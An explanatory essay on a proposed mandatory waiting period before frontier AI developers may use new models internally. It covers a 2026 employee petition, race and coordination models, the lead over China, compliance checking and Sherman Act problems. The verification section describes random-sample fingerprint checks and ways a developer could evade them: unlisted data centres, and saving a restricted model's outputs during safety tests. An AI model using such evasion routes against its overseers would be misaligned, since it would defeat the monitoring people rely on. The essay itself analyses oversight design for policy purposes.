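In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a petition, reprinted in full by thezvi, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both men's companies endorsed the petition.

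An early count of the petition's signatures found 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Meta's chief scientist also signed, but SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was absent. Signing requires little sacrifice, so the petition doesn't show that anyone would accept a loss. It does suggest that many insiders, like Fudenberg and Koh, see the problem as one of coordination. Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, wrote that no actor is willing to stop alone.

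Anthropic and OpenAI have disagreed about who should set the pace of AI development. In June, Anthropic called for a way for developers to coordinate and verify a slowdown or pause, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The same week, OpenAI argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately make the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A waiting period required by law would satisfy both companies.

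### Whether one length can suit every developer

The best argument for a fixed waiting period is that everyone can understand it. Rivals may argue for months about whether a model is safe enough, but they can easily agree on whether 60 days have passed. A fixed minimum also protects a developer's safety staff from pressure, because they can't waive it for an executive who wants to start using a promising model on day three. When OpenAI or Anthropic decides case by case, the people who judge the evidence work for the company that profits from a quick approval.

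In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when detection is slow, firms need less trust to stop on a common date than to stop one after the other. The proposed rules offer less of this advantage because the waiting period starts separately for each AI model. Developers finish their models at different times, so one of them is always waiting while a rival is already using its latest model.

The length of the wait is also arbitrary, and proposals range from 14 days to nine months. Agreeing on a length matters more than finding the perfect one, because a wait that is slightly too long or too short loses little. The arbitrariness becomes a serious problem if the chosen wait is far shorter than the time the important tests take.

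A harder problem is that the same wait can set some developers back more than others. Suppose developer A finishes a model on 1 March and developer B finishes an equally good one on 15 April. Under a 60-day wait, A can use its model for AI research from 30 April and B from 14 June, so A keeps its 45-day lead.

Now suppose the rule covers only models that advance the frontier. B's model only matches A's, so B can use it immediately, 15 days before A, the leader, can use its own. A rule that compared each model with its developer's previous models would avoid this, as would a rule without a threshold.

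A developer outside the rule gains even more. If developer C finishes an equally good model on 1 May and doesn't have to wait, it starts using it one day after A starts using its own. Without the rule, A would have had a 61-day head start.

### Outsiders and China

The most obvious outsiders are the companies behind open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Suppose the best of these models is three months behind the best public closed models. A 60-day wait would equal about two-thirds of that gap, and a 90-day wait nearly all of it. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests suggested a longer gap of four to seven months.

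A single 90-day wait would not necessarily erase the lead because, as Gould and Bostock point out, American developers would keep doing research with their previous models during the wait. If a 60-day wait slowed their progress by 13 per cent, as Tadepalli's formula implies, an outsider that continued at the leaders' old speed would need about 23 months to close a three-month gap. If AI did all the research, a 60-day wait would slow progress by 22 per cent and the outsider would need about 14 months. A 90-day wait would shorten that to about 10 months.

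The real lead could last longer than this. The gap between public models leaves out the better models that leading developers have in-house. Outsiders also learn from the leaders' published methods and train on their models' outputs, so they may slow down when the leaders do. But the gap could close much faster if somebody stole a leading model's weights. Protecting the weights would reduce how much companies lose by obeying a waiting rule.

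Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states. He would keep American controls on exports to China while seeking cooperation on safety, and he welcomes the incident-reporting hotline that the White House has set up with China. He thinks the United States can slow down somewhat without waiting for China to agree.

Lifland thinks America's lead is too short to make AI safe without an international agreement. He would pause AI research early, partly to show China that America is serious. If China refused to negotiate and was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as America could without losing.

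A model in *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) helps explain why fear of disaster might not be enough to make the two countries cooperate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first country to deploy a very powerful AI gains 100 if it is safe, and the other gains nothing. There is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which each country loses 1,000. On average, deploying first is then worth −120 and coming second is worth −200. Both countries would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather be first than second because the expected loss of 200 from a disaster is the same either way.

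Tan argues that smaller disasters would not stop such a race either, because the winner would still take everything. The race would end only if the country that caused a disaster bore much more of the harm, or if coming second were worth something.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that a country faces the same danger whether or not it holds back, because its rival will deploy anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint may lead the rival to stop too, which would remove the danger. Amodei and Lifland differ on a similar point. An early American pause is worth much more if China might respond to it than if China would just use the time to catch up.

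A 60-day wait is a limited way to test whether competing developers would keep to a shared wait. It is too short to lose most of the lead over China at once, and the government could suspend it if China closed the gap. But because the commitment is limited, China might not see it as much of a concession.

### How anyone would know

Rivals can rely on each other to keep to a wait on internal use only if somebody checks what happens inside each company. Outsiders can see a public release the day it happens, but not which model wrote a developer's training code.

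Amodei would rely on independent evaluators inside each company, and he notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommends similar steps across the industry. Evaluators could check the fingerprint of the model used in each computing job against a list of models still in their waiting period.

Evaluators could catch a developer secretly using a restricted model by checking only a random sample of its internal jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer runs 10,000 jobs a day and uses the model for 20 of them. Evaluators who check 100 random jobs a day have an 18 per cent chance of catching it on any one day and a 75 per cent chance within a week. Over a 60-day wait, they would almost certainly catch it.

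The calculation assumes that the evaluators can see every job and identify the model behind it. Work done in a data centre missing from their list would have an unlimited detection lag. A developer could also copy a restricted model's ideas without running it again, for example by saving thousands of its suggestions during permitted safety tests. To detect this, evaluators would have to examine what staff did with the test results, which is much harder than matching fingerprints.

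Rivals also need to hear about a breach. Evaluators who work under confidentiality agreements might report it only to the company or a regulator, and the other developers would keep waiting without knowing. A rule could require the regulator to announce serious breaches within a few days. The announcement would only need to reveal that the model was used early.

The tools that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their models could supply some of these records. But each company controls its own tools, and they are meant to detect dangerous behaviour, so they would not flag a model that behaves well while doing research before its waiting period ends.

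### Whether competition law allows it

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly might well violate it. In September 2026, Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption.

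Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. According to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They say the companies largely made this agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals.

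*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely on the executives' public statements and on OpenAI's confirmation that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They have no leaked emails or secret minutes, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

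It is far from clear that developers made a contract to slow down by agreeing with an essay on the same day, and no court has ruled on this yet. But the lawsuit could discourage developers from even discussing a shared wait. Geoff Penington, who signed the July petition at OpenAI, had already listed antitrust among the problems with coordinating a slowdown.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that leading AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging" because it suspected the companies of trying to protect themselves from newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Some senators were more sympathetic and tried to add an exemption to a defence bill, according to Gold (2026),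 in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

Most competition experts who answered a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. The Justice Department can tell companies in a "business review letter" whether it expects to challenge a plan. Several experts thought courts could already distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel by weighing an agreement's effects on competition.

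One expert doubted that safety could count in that weighing, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work, but the Court rejected this defence. Another expert warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out.

A wait required by law largely avoids these problems, because each developer would be obeying the government instead of keeping a promise to its rivals. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that even the plaintiffs do not object to AI companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. A single developer can also adopt a wait on its own, as Anthropic has. A private agreement among the leading companies carries the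 greatest legal risk and would be the hardest to enforce, because the companies could hardly ask a court to uphold it.
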